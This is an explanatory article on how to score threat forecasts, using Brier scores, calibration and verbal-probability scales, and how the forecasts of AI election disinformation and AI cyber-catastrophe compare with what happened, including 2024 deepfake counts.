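# Forecasts of AI election disinformation and AI cyber-catastrophe compared with what happened

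## What a threat forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

A threat forecast is a statement, with or without a number, that a given harm will or will not happen by some date. People have made many such forecasts about AI, and two groups, those on election disinformation and cyber-catastrophe, have a long enough record to check.

One group of forecasts concerns elections. Countries with about half the world's population held elections in 2024, and in the months before, governments, think tanks and AI researchers warned that deepfakes would mislead voters on a scale that could upset results. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Deepfakes circulated in many countries, but there is little sign that any of them decided a national election.

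The other group is much older. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told the US Congress that its poorly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor" waiting to happen, and in 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta was still using nearly the same phrase. There have been expensive attacks since 1991, but none comparable to Pearl Harbor. Since 2023 many of the people giving the warning have named AI as the reason the catastrophe is near, and the record is still changing in December 2026. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that the bureau said on 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and police. A day later, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reported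 that the bureau had listed 102 IP addresses and wanted organisations to respond with automatic containment and human sign-off on payments.

### Capability, use and harm

People who argue about such warnings are often arguing about different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when an AI capability first exists, when products and workplaces adopt it, and when its effects on society become measurable. It points out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

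The same split works for threats, except that a threat does not need wide adoption, since a single group of attackers may be enough. The three levels are capability (what AI can do), use (whether people use it that way) and harm (how much damage follows).

In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, voters received phone calls in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, still won the primary on write-in votes. Nobody has a good count of how many people, if any, stayed at home because of the call. A forecaster who had predicted that someone would clone a candidate's voice in the 2024 campaign was right about that, but wrong if they had also predicted that it would swing the vote.

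The cyber case is similar so far. AI agents can now carry out much of an attack with little human help, and attackers are using them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on federal agencies. It is harder to tell how much harm such attacks have caused. Weeks before the FBI's warning, outages that could easily be mistaken for the predicted catastrophe hit Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture did report a cybersecurity incident.

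If the harm needs the use, and the use needs the capability, the probability of the harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(use, given the capability) × P(harm, given the use)

If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a dangerous AI tool will exist, an 80% chance that people will misuse it if it does, and a 10% chance that this misuse will cause serious harm, the probability of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, or about 7%. So a forecaster can be nearly certain that a dangerous tool will exist and that people will misuse it, and should still give disaster a low probability if misuse is unlikely to cause serious harm.

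The time between levels also varies. Sarma and colleagues note that factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A threat forecast therefore needs a date. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe two standard defences of an undated prediction in trouble: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. They add that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%.

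### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

People can score a forecast only after it resolves, meaning that rules they fixed in advance give the answer. They can then ask two separate questions about the forecaster.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination, which much of the statistical literature calls resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Both are properties of a set of forecasts. We learn very little from a single 70% forecast that fails, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts should fail about three times in ten.

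Most careful forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in a set of past cases called the reference class. In September 2011 a US intelligence tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that their best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as quiet weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone. Starting at 20% was still sound practice, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

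Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no class is ever clearly correct and that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition. Someone estimating the chance of an AI-driven cyber-catastrophe could count every year since 1991, only the large attacks, or past moments when attackers suddenly got better tools, and each choice would give a different answer. For human extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem makes the estimates too unreliable to use in policy. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, are more hopeful about forecasting events that only seem unique. On more than 500 questions about wars, leaders and pandemics, their combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time.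 Election fakes and cyberattacks have happened many times in some form, so they resemble those questions much more than extinction does. The very largest cyber-catastrophe falls somewhere in between.

### The Brier score

The usual way to put calibration and discrimination into one number comes from weather forecasting. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

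Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take one forecaster who says 70% and another who says 10%:

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

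Because the errors are squared, a confident miss worsens the score far more than a hesitant one. Forecasting 50% for every question gives a score of 0.25 (Lu, 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*), so a higher average means the forecasts were less accurate than that.

If the event doesn't happen, the 10% forecaster scores better by 0.48, but one outcome is not enough to show which forecaster is better. Over many similar questions, the 70% forecaster scores better if such events happen more than 40% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and the 10% forecaster does if they happen less often.

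A forecaster cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. If they believe the probability is p and report f, they should expect a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Their choice of f doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score with this property. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

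Published scores are not always on the same scale. Brier added the squared errors for the event and for its opposite, so his scores run from 0 to 2, and for yes-or-no questions they are exactly double the ones above. Mellers and colleagues use his version, in which a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if right and 1.62 if wrong. In the 2019 chapter, however, they print the two-part sum for a 60% forecast but give its value as 0.16, which is the one-part score. The sum is 0.32. The scores below are all on the 0-to-1 scale.

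In an invented example, ten countries hold elections, and three forecasters each estimate how likely it is that each country's election authority will have to correct a deepfake of a candidate during the campaign. This happens in four of the countries.

| Country | Did it happen? | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
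| 4 | no | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | no | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | yes | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| 7 | no | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 8 | no | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 9 | no | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | no | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.24** | **0.20** | **0.22** |

Ada gives all ten countries the base rate, 40%. She is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens in four of them, but her forecasts don't help an official decide where to send staff. Ben is just as well calibrated, since the event happens in three of the five countries he puts at 60% and one of the five he puts at 20%. His forecasts do help the official, because they distinguish higher-risk countries from lower-risk ones. Cleo perfectly separates the countries where the event happens from those where it doesn't, but she is poorly calibrated, because she puts 60% on six events that never happen.

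Statisticians can split the score to show this: Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability. Variability depends only on the base rate and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all three. Ada's calibration error and discrimination are both zero, so her score is 0.24. Ben has no calibration error and 0.04 of discrimination. Cleo has the most discrimination possible here, 0.24, but her calibration error of 0.22 cancels nearly all the benefit. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a team of weather scientists, explains in its guide to checking forecasts that recalibration can improve a biased forecast that still distinguishes events from non-events. Cleo's fault is therefore easier to fix, because she could lower her numbers, whereas no adjustment to Ada's would make them distinguish events from non-events.

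The rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill, according to the same guide. Someone who had forecast "no cyber-catastrophe this year" every year since 1991 would have an excellent record, but the forecast would be no help in a year when one happened.

Forecasters who overstate rare risks are just as hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of a trillion forecasts before the Brier score has a 95% chance of ranking them correctly. A rough calculation puts the number nearer a thousand if both answer the same questions and all of those concern rare events, but nobody has that many resolved forecasts of cyber-catastrophe.

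### What scored forecasting has found

Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. Collins describes a typical question, which offered three possible outcomes (a government gains strength, holds its position or loses it) and asked the expert to divide ten points among them. Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately.

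The experts Philip Tetlock studied were overconfident. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, he said in an interview (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). Simple rules that projected the recent past forward did better than the experts, and experts with one big idea ("hedgehogs") did worse on both measures than those who drew on many small ones ("foxes"), according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock also said in the interview that people overestimate change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. If that holds for threats, forecasts for the next year will probably be too high and forecasts for the next decade too low.

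Many people took the study to prove that experts cannot beat random guessing. Tetlock and colleagues think it does not support that conclusion, because it measured how well experts forecast when they had little at stake. The study had no competition and no public winners, and Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part.

The later tournaments tested how accurate forecasters could become. In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, had five university-based teams compete on the same questions, scored by Brier score. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. After the first year they put its 60 most accurate volunteers, the top 2%, into five groups of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, a term now used for people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

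The 60 superforecasters' scores did not slip back toward the average in the second year, as they should have if the group had merely been lucky. On forecasts made in the last week of a question, Mellers and colleagues give the superforecasters an average score of 0.035, against 0.13 for untrained people working alone. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question while ordinary team members made 1.6. Training and better ways of combining forecasts helped the whole project, but part of the superforecasters' advantage was clearly skill. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they were highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions.

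It is less clear how well this applies to AI threats. Most of the questions closed within a year, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Warnings about the next election fit that range, but warnings about a once-in-a-generation cyberattack do not. When superforecasters and AI specialists spent months in 2022 debating whether AI could wipe out humanity, their estimates stayed far apart.

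### Alarmist and dismissive errors

An alarmist error is forecasting a higher probability or greater size for a harm than the evidence available at the time supported. A dismissive error is forecasting a lower probability or smaller size for a capability, a use or a harm than that evidence supported. A 70% forecast of something that never happened may therefore have been reasonable, and a 1% forecast may have been reckless even though nothing went wrong.

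Not every warning about an unlikely event is alarmist. The weather scientists' guide gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of missing an event are so serious that forecasting it too often can be justified. An election official may likewise be right to rehearse for a deepfake that has a 5% chance of appearing. But telling the public that the chance is 50% in order to get the budget is an alarmist error, even if the rehearsal turns out to be useful.

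One forecast can be both dismissive about what AI can do and alarmist about what would follow. Suppose the evidence supports the figures used earlier, which were 90% for the capability, 80% for the use and 10% for serious harm. Multiplied together, they give 7.2%. A forecaster who doubts the technology but vividly imagines the damage might say 30%, 80% and 30%, which also gives 7.2%. Scoring only the final number would miss both errors.

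## Turning a warning into a claim that can be checked

Most of the election warnings of 2023 and early 2024 can't be given a Brier score as written, because they include no probability and often don't specify what would prove them right. An auditor first has to find the original wording, then write down the event, the threshold (how large or serious the event has to be), the place, the deadline and the probability, and mark whatever is missing. An auditor who fills a gap with a guess should say so, since the guess may determine the result.

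### The original wording

The most quoted warning came from the World Economic Forum, whose *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The survey behind the ranking did not include a question on whether AI fakes would upset the coming elections, but many people took the result as a prediction that they would.

The World Economic Forum polled 1,490 people from business, universities, government and civil society in September and October 2023. For the two-year ranking, respondents scored the severity of 34 risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores, as it explains in an appendix. Misinformation and disinformation came first with 4.7, and war between states came fifth with 4.2. About 16% of respondents gave misinformation a 7, while 24% gave it 3 or less. For this ranking, the Forum did not ask how probable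 the risks were, and its definition of misinformation and disinformation mentioned neither AI nor elections.

A separate question came closer to a forecast. Respondents could pick up to five of 20 risks as the most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2024, and 53% picked "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", second only to extreme weather at 66%. That question covers AI and likelihood, and it has a deadline. But 53% is a share of respondents, and we can't tell from it what probability any of them had in mind. Someone who gave the crisis a 10% chance could still have picked it if the other risks looked less likely.

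The election prediction itself is in the chapter that the Forum's staff wrote to accompany the survey. They wrote that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies over the next two years".

People merged these three statements as they repeated them. The insurer Zurich, a partner in the report, wrote in *Global Risks Report 2024 Disinformation environmental threats rise to the top* (2024) that respondents had ranked the risks "most likely to have an impact", replacing severity with likelihood. The IBTimes UK headline, *AI-Powered Misinformation Is The World's Biggest Short-Term Threat, Claims New Report*, added AI to an item that didn't mention it. Critics of the warnings make mistakes too. Simon and Altay (2025), who argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that fears about AI and elections were overblown, write that the Forum's 2024 and 2025 reports listed "adverse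 outcomes of AI technologies" as potentially severe within two years. In the 2024 ranking, that item came 29th out of 34.

The global ranking also hid large differences between countries. The Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders which risks most threatened their own country over the next two years. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first in India, sixth in the United States, 11th in the United Kingdom and 22nd in South Africa, all of which had elections coming up.

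### Event, threshold, place, deadline, probability

On 8 January 2024 the political-risk firm Eurasia Group published *The Top Risks of 2024*, its annual forecast of the political risks most likely to play out that year. The fourth item, *Ungoverned AI* (2024), predicted that domestic and foreign actors, notably Russia, would use generative AI to influence campaigns and "sow political chaos on an unprecedented scale".

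The forecast covers 2024 and the whole world, with divided Western societies especially at risk, but the event it predicts is harder to pin down. Read literally, the sentence means only that somebody will use AI in the hope of causing chaos, so a single batch of AI-written Russian posts might be enough to make it true. Most readers will have understood it to mean that the chaos would happen. Neither reading gives a threshold for "unprecedented". No outcome could contradict the later statement that AI "may or may not have a disruptive impact on markets or geopolitics this year".

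Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a vaguer warning, with a worry and a date but no event that would show whether he was right. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator asked him whether people should worry about language models that help campaigns work out how to move voters. CNN (2023) quoted his reply that this was among "my areas of greatest concern", with an election coming the next year and the models getting better. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he also said that he was nervous but that people adapt quickly, as they did when photoshopped images fooled them for a while and they then learned to be suspicious. He expected AI to be like that "but on steroids", and said it would take company policies, regulation and public education to deal with it.

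Public surveys are hard to check for a different reason. In a 2023 poll reported in the Associated Press' *Most adults think AI will add to election misinformation in 2024* (2023), 58% of US adults expected AI tools to increase the spread of false information in the 2024 elections, and 6% expected a decrease. Checking this forecast would require knowing how much false information would have spread without AI.

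*Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024) reports a later, better-known survey by Pew Research Center. It ran from 26 August to 2 September 2024, about ten weeks before the vote, which is too late to count among the early warnings. In the survey, 39% of adults thought people would use AI mostly for bad purposes in the presidential campaign, and 5% thought mostly for good. Pew also asked about half of its 9,720 respondents how concerned they were that people trying to influence the election would use AI to create and distribute misleading information about the candidates, and 57% were extremely or very concerned.

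Concern depends on both how likely an event seems and how serious it would be. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a fake will decide a presidential election can reasonably be very concerned about it. The event in Pew's question had also already happened, in the New Hampshire calls that January.

### What the sceptics predicted

Some researchers predicted that little would happen. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) challenged the common arguments that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized.

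On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already holds far more than anyone reads, and a small, very active group does most of the reading because its members seek it out. On quality, they pointed out that people have long been able to make convincing fakes with Photoshop, and that liars often don't bother to. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and see much more reliable content than false content. For AI to change that balance, it would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content. On personalisation, they argued that reaching people with a message costs more than writing it, and that tailored political advertising has small effects at best.

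Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had made the point about distribution first. In March 2023, after Meta's language model LLaMA leaked, they argued in an essay that a tidal wave of disinformation was unlikely, because producing disinformation was already cheap and the hard part was getting people to see and believe it. They developed the argument that June in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, and warned that the panic over disinformation was drawing attention away from harms such as fake pornography of real women.

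These forecasts should be tested in the same way as the warnings. Simon, Altay and Mercier expected "at best modest effects", but they didn't say how large an effect would have proved them wrong, and they set no deadline. Their evidence came mostly from rich democracies, and they said they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. They set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots could befriend people and then mislead them. They wrote about misinformation in general and discussed elections mainly through research on political advertising. Two years later, in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, two of the three cited the article as evidence that they had doubted AI's effect on elections from early on. That is a fair reading, but the claim to test is about how much misinformation people see and how much it persuades them.

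| Statement | Event | Threshold | Place | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, survey ranking | False information spreads and people lose trust in facts and authority | "Significant" | World | About two years | None (average severity 4.7 out of 7) |
| World Economic Forum, chapter text | False information disrupts elections | "Radically" | "Several economies" | About two years | "May" |
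| Eurasia Group | People use AI to influence campaigns and sow chaos | "Unprecedented scale" | World, especially the West | End of 2024 | "Will" |
| Altman at the Senate | AI manipulates voters | None | United States, by implication | 2024 election | None |
| Poll reported by the Associated Press | AI increases the spread of false information | Any increase | United States | 2024 elections | None (58% of adults expected it) |
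| Simon, Altay and Mercier | AI makes misinformation spread further or persuade more | More than "modest" | Rich democracies | None | Unlikely, without a number |

None of the six statements includes a probability that anyone could score.

### Two warnings as questions

An auditor can still turn some of them into questions that resolve. The Forum's sentence about elections might become:

*Between 10 January 2024 and 10 January 2026, will courts or election authorities in at least three countries annul, postpone or rerun a national vote and give false information as a reason?*

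In this question, "several" means three and "radically disrupt" means an official decision that anyone can look up. The question leaves out AI because the Forum's sentence was about false information of every kind. A defender of the Forum could reasonably object that this threshold is too high, since an election can suffer badly without a court stepping in. A second question with a lower threshold would address that.

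Eurasia Group's sentence, read as a forecast of harm, might become:

*By 31 December 2024, will a court or election authority in a country of more than ten million people annul or postpone a national election and name the use of AI as a reason?*

The question is still not precise enough. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, citing, among other reasons, the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. The question as written would probably resolve yes. If it required the court to identify a particular AI fake that had misled voters, it would resolve no. Neither version is obviously the right reading of "political chaos on an unprecedented scale".

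An auditor who turns a warning into a checkable question after the event can steer the result, even without meaning to. Drafting the question from the original text before looking up what happened helps, as does asking someone who made the warning and someone who doubted it whether they accept the wording. If they can't agree, the auditor can publish the result under each version.

It is much easier to turn a warning into a checkable claim in advance. *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet*, an opinion piece in The Daily Beast (2024), recalls that the researcher Tim Hwang, a long-time doubter, arranged a bet in 2018 on whether a significant deepfake would appear by the end of that year. The bettors defined "significant" as a video about a political candidate that passed two million views before anyone debunked it. Even people who think two million was the wrong number can't dispute who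 won.

The claim still lacks a probability, so an auditor has to choose one. If the auditor reads Eurasia Group's "will" as 95% and the answer turns out to be no, the firm's Brier score is 0.90. If the auditor reads it as 60%, the score is 0.36.

### Words in place of numbers

A verbal probability is a word such as "likely" used in place of a number, and people can take the same word to mean very different odds. In 1951, the CIA's office for intelligence estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who ran the office, what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

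Sherman Kent told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed fixing the meanings of such words. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, and it did not become a firm rule in his time.

Experiments have since found the same problem well beyond one office. In the 1970s, researchers asked 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports to put a percentage on sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. For many of the phrases, the officers' answers differed by tens of percentage points. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested the terms of the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a chance of more than 90%. Their volunteers tended to give figures much closer to 50%, even when they had the definitions in front of them.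 A larger study in 24 countries (2014) found the same pull towards 50%, and that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared next to the word.

British intelligence analysts now use a standard scale, the probability yardstick:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
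| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The bands have gaps between them so that an analyst doesn't have to decide between 75% and 76%. Some of the terms would surprise an ordinary reader. For example, "realistic possibility" means nearly even odds on this scale, though it sounds like a small chance.

The yardstick makes official forecasts much easier to check than more vivid ones, because it gives each probability term a numerical range. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC (2023), judged that people would "almost certainly" use large language models to generate fabricated content, and that deepfake campaigns were "likely" to become more advanced before the next general election, due by January 2025. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* states that the NCSC's assessment team uses the yardstick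 for every judgement. On that scale the first claim means at least 95% and the second 55–75%. The claims are still loosely defined, since one fabricated article would satisfy the first and the second needs some measure of "advanced". But readers can look up the probabilities the NCSC meant, which they can't do for Eurasia Group's "will" or the Forum's "may".

### Forecast or warning

A forecaster wants the stated probability to match what happens, while someone who issues a warning wants people to prevent the outcome and may be glad to be wrong. A forecast should therefore be scored on its accuracy, and a warning should be judged by whether the evidence at the time showed enough risk to justify the precautions.

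Authors often switch between forecasting and warning. Eurasia Group called its list a forecast in January 2024, but a year later, in *AI Unbound* (2025), it wrote that "we cautioned" that efforts to put guardrails on AI would fall short. Eurasia Group's subsidiary GZERO reviewed the whole list in *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* and summarized the AI item as a claim that technology would outrun regulation. The summary left out the sentence about political chaos, which was the half of the prediction more likely to be wrong.

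The Forum was more open about its purpose. In the preface to the 2024 report, its managing director, Saadia Zahidi, described the report as a call to action and wrote that "the future is not fixed". Egypt Independent quotes her saying that the survey is not "a crystal ball". Altman also asked for regulation in the same answer where he raised the worry.

A warning should be classified by what its author wrote before the outcome was known. It counts as a forecast if the author called it one or wrote that something *will* happen by a date. If the author said what would happen *unless* somebody acted, the condition becomes part of the question, which resolves only if nobody acted. Election warnings with a clear "unless" are hard to find, which matters because governments and companies did act. In a 2024 analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler list new laws and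 a joint pledge by technology companies among the reasons AI disinformation had less effect than predicted. They may be right. But an author who named no condition beforehand can't add one afterwards, because the statement would then count as a success whether or not the harm occurred.

### Choosing which predictions to check

The easiest predictions to find are the ones journalists liked. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb" in February 2024, and Carr and Köhler built their analysis around the phrase. *Don't Panic (Yet)* opens with a forecast of "tech-enabled Armageddon". An auditor who collects phrases like these will find many alarmist errors, because their exaggeration made them quotable. The British agency also forecast that people would use language models to make things up, but hardly anyone repeated that forecast.

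Sceptics can also be chosen with hindsight. The Daily Beast named several who "now appear prescient", but it did so in the summer of 2024, when it was already visible that no disaster had happened. It also mentioned Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher who complained in late 2023 about "AI minimizers" and later compared AI's effect on misinformation to a snowball's effect on the ocean. Either side could quote him, so an audit should include both statements with their dates.

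The auditor needs a rule for collecting statements before reading any of them. For example, the auditor could collect everything about AI and elections in the annual reports that a fixed list of agencies, risk firms and AI companies published between January 2023 and January 2024, along with every published reply to them. Many of these statements will be too vague to check. The auditor should count those and publish the number, because leaving them out would make the debate look more precise than it was.

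## Checking the 2024 election forecasts against the record

People used AI in most countries that held national elections in 2024, but AI-generated content made up only a small share of the false material that fact-checkers collected. Researchers disagree much more about how often the use was deceptive or harmful, mainly because they counted different things.

### How many fakes there were

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, monitored the European Parliament election in June 2024 and the snap elections that followed in France and the UK. Its researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign and 11 in the other two combined, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Sam Stockwell, who wrote the institute's report, said many people had feared there would be many more.

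This count includes only items that spread widely and that the researchers confirmed were made with AI. They relied on open sources, mostly news coverage and published research, so they could find only fakes that someone had already noticed. The count also doesn't show how many people saw each item.

In September 2024 Stockwell wrote that there was "no evidence" that AI fakes had meaningfully affected the results in Britain or Europe. By January 2025 he was slightly more cautious, telling a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that there was "no conclusive evidence". He also described harms largely unrelated to the results. People made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, many of whom said the clips had distressed them. Others accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and the candidate received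 online abuse.

### AI's share of the misinformation

The News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, collected 941 false items about the US presidential race and found that 6% involved AI, according to its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The share was almost the same in an earlier tally in the group's *Track the trends*, at 45 of 672. The most common tactic, used in 147 items, was to make a claim without evidence.

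The true share may be somewhat higher than 6%, because AI images and cloned voices are much easier to recognise than AI-written text. A chatbot could have written some of those 147 bare claims without anyone being able to tell. The figure also leaves out cases where people dismissed real pictures as fakes. In August 2024, for example, some accounts claimed that AI had generated the photographs of large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies.

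Other counts were lower. *Don't Panic (Yet)* collects results from the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, from Rahman and colleagues in Bangladesh, and from Garimella and Chauchard, who studied WhatsApp messages in India. Meta reported the lowest figure in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024), by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share involving AI |
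|---|---|---|
| News Literacy Project | 941 false items about the US presidential race | 6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Items that professional fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 of its own fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, true and false | About 1% |
| Clegg, for Meta | Fact-checked misinformation during major elections | Under 1% |

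Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) explains that Meta's figure comes from the ratings of the company's fact-checking partners, who examine only some of what people post. Clegg compared AI content about elections, politics and social topics with *all* fact-checked misinformation, which as worded would include false claims about health or celebrities. If only a quarter of that misinformation was political, for example, AI could have made up nearly 4% of the political part and Meta's statement would still be true. Meta published no totals, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual share. *Don't Panic (Yet)* leaves out the restriction to political topics and reports that less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation was AI-generated.

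Meta also had an interest in reporting that its policies had worked, though Clegg disclosed some less flattering details. Fake videos about the US election, which US intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps. In the month before that election, Meta refused 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Harris, Tim Walz or Joe Biden. Many of the requests may have been for jokes, and Meta gave no breakdown, but they clearly far outnumbered the political images that any fact-checker examined.

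All of these are shares of items, and a small share of items can reach a large audience. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* measured the audience directly, combining surveys of 1,069 American adults with logs of about six million web visits. It found that the share of Americans visiting untrustworthy websites had continued to fall. That is evidence against a flood of AI-written fake news sites, but web logs don't show what people heard in a voice message or saw in a private group.

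### How much of it was deceptive

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They report that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Four of the others were financial scams that used a politician's face. Excluding the scams, 35 of 74 cases (47%) were attempts to deceive voters. Kapoor and Narayanan originally wrote that most of the use was not deceptive, then corrected this to half.

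Campaigning was the most common honest use of AI. In 19 of 22 campaign cases, candidates or their supporters seemed to be trying to improve their material rather than mislead anyone. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters. In Venezuela, journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government retaliation.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired stage actor and no AI. In India, someone took a speech in which the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said that Narendra Modi would not win, and cut out the word "not".

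This is good evidence that the people behind the fakes of 2024 could have made similar ones without AI. It is weaker evidence about later elections, because the estimate covers the cost of one item at a time. A few hundred dollars is little to pay for a single robocall, but the total is large for a thousand different recordings in ten languages. Kapoor and Narayanan were also checking their own 2023 prediction that there would be no tidal wave of AI disinformation, and they judged intent and cost themselves. They acknowledge that WIRED's list may have many gaps. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, a similar tracker that starts in September 2023, had 133 entries when they wrote.

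### How many countries it reached

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation in Zurich, surveyed all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Its researchers found 215 reported incidents of generative AI use, an average of about four per country, and 80% of the countries had at least one (*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide*, 2025).

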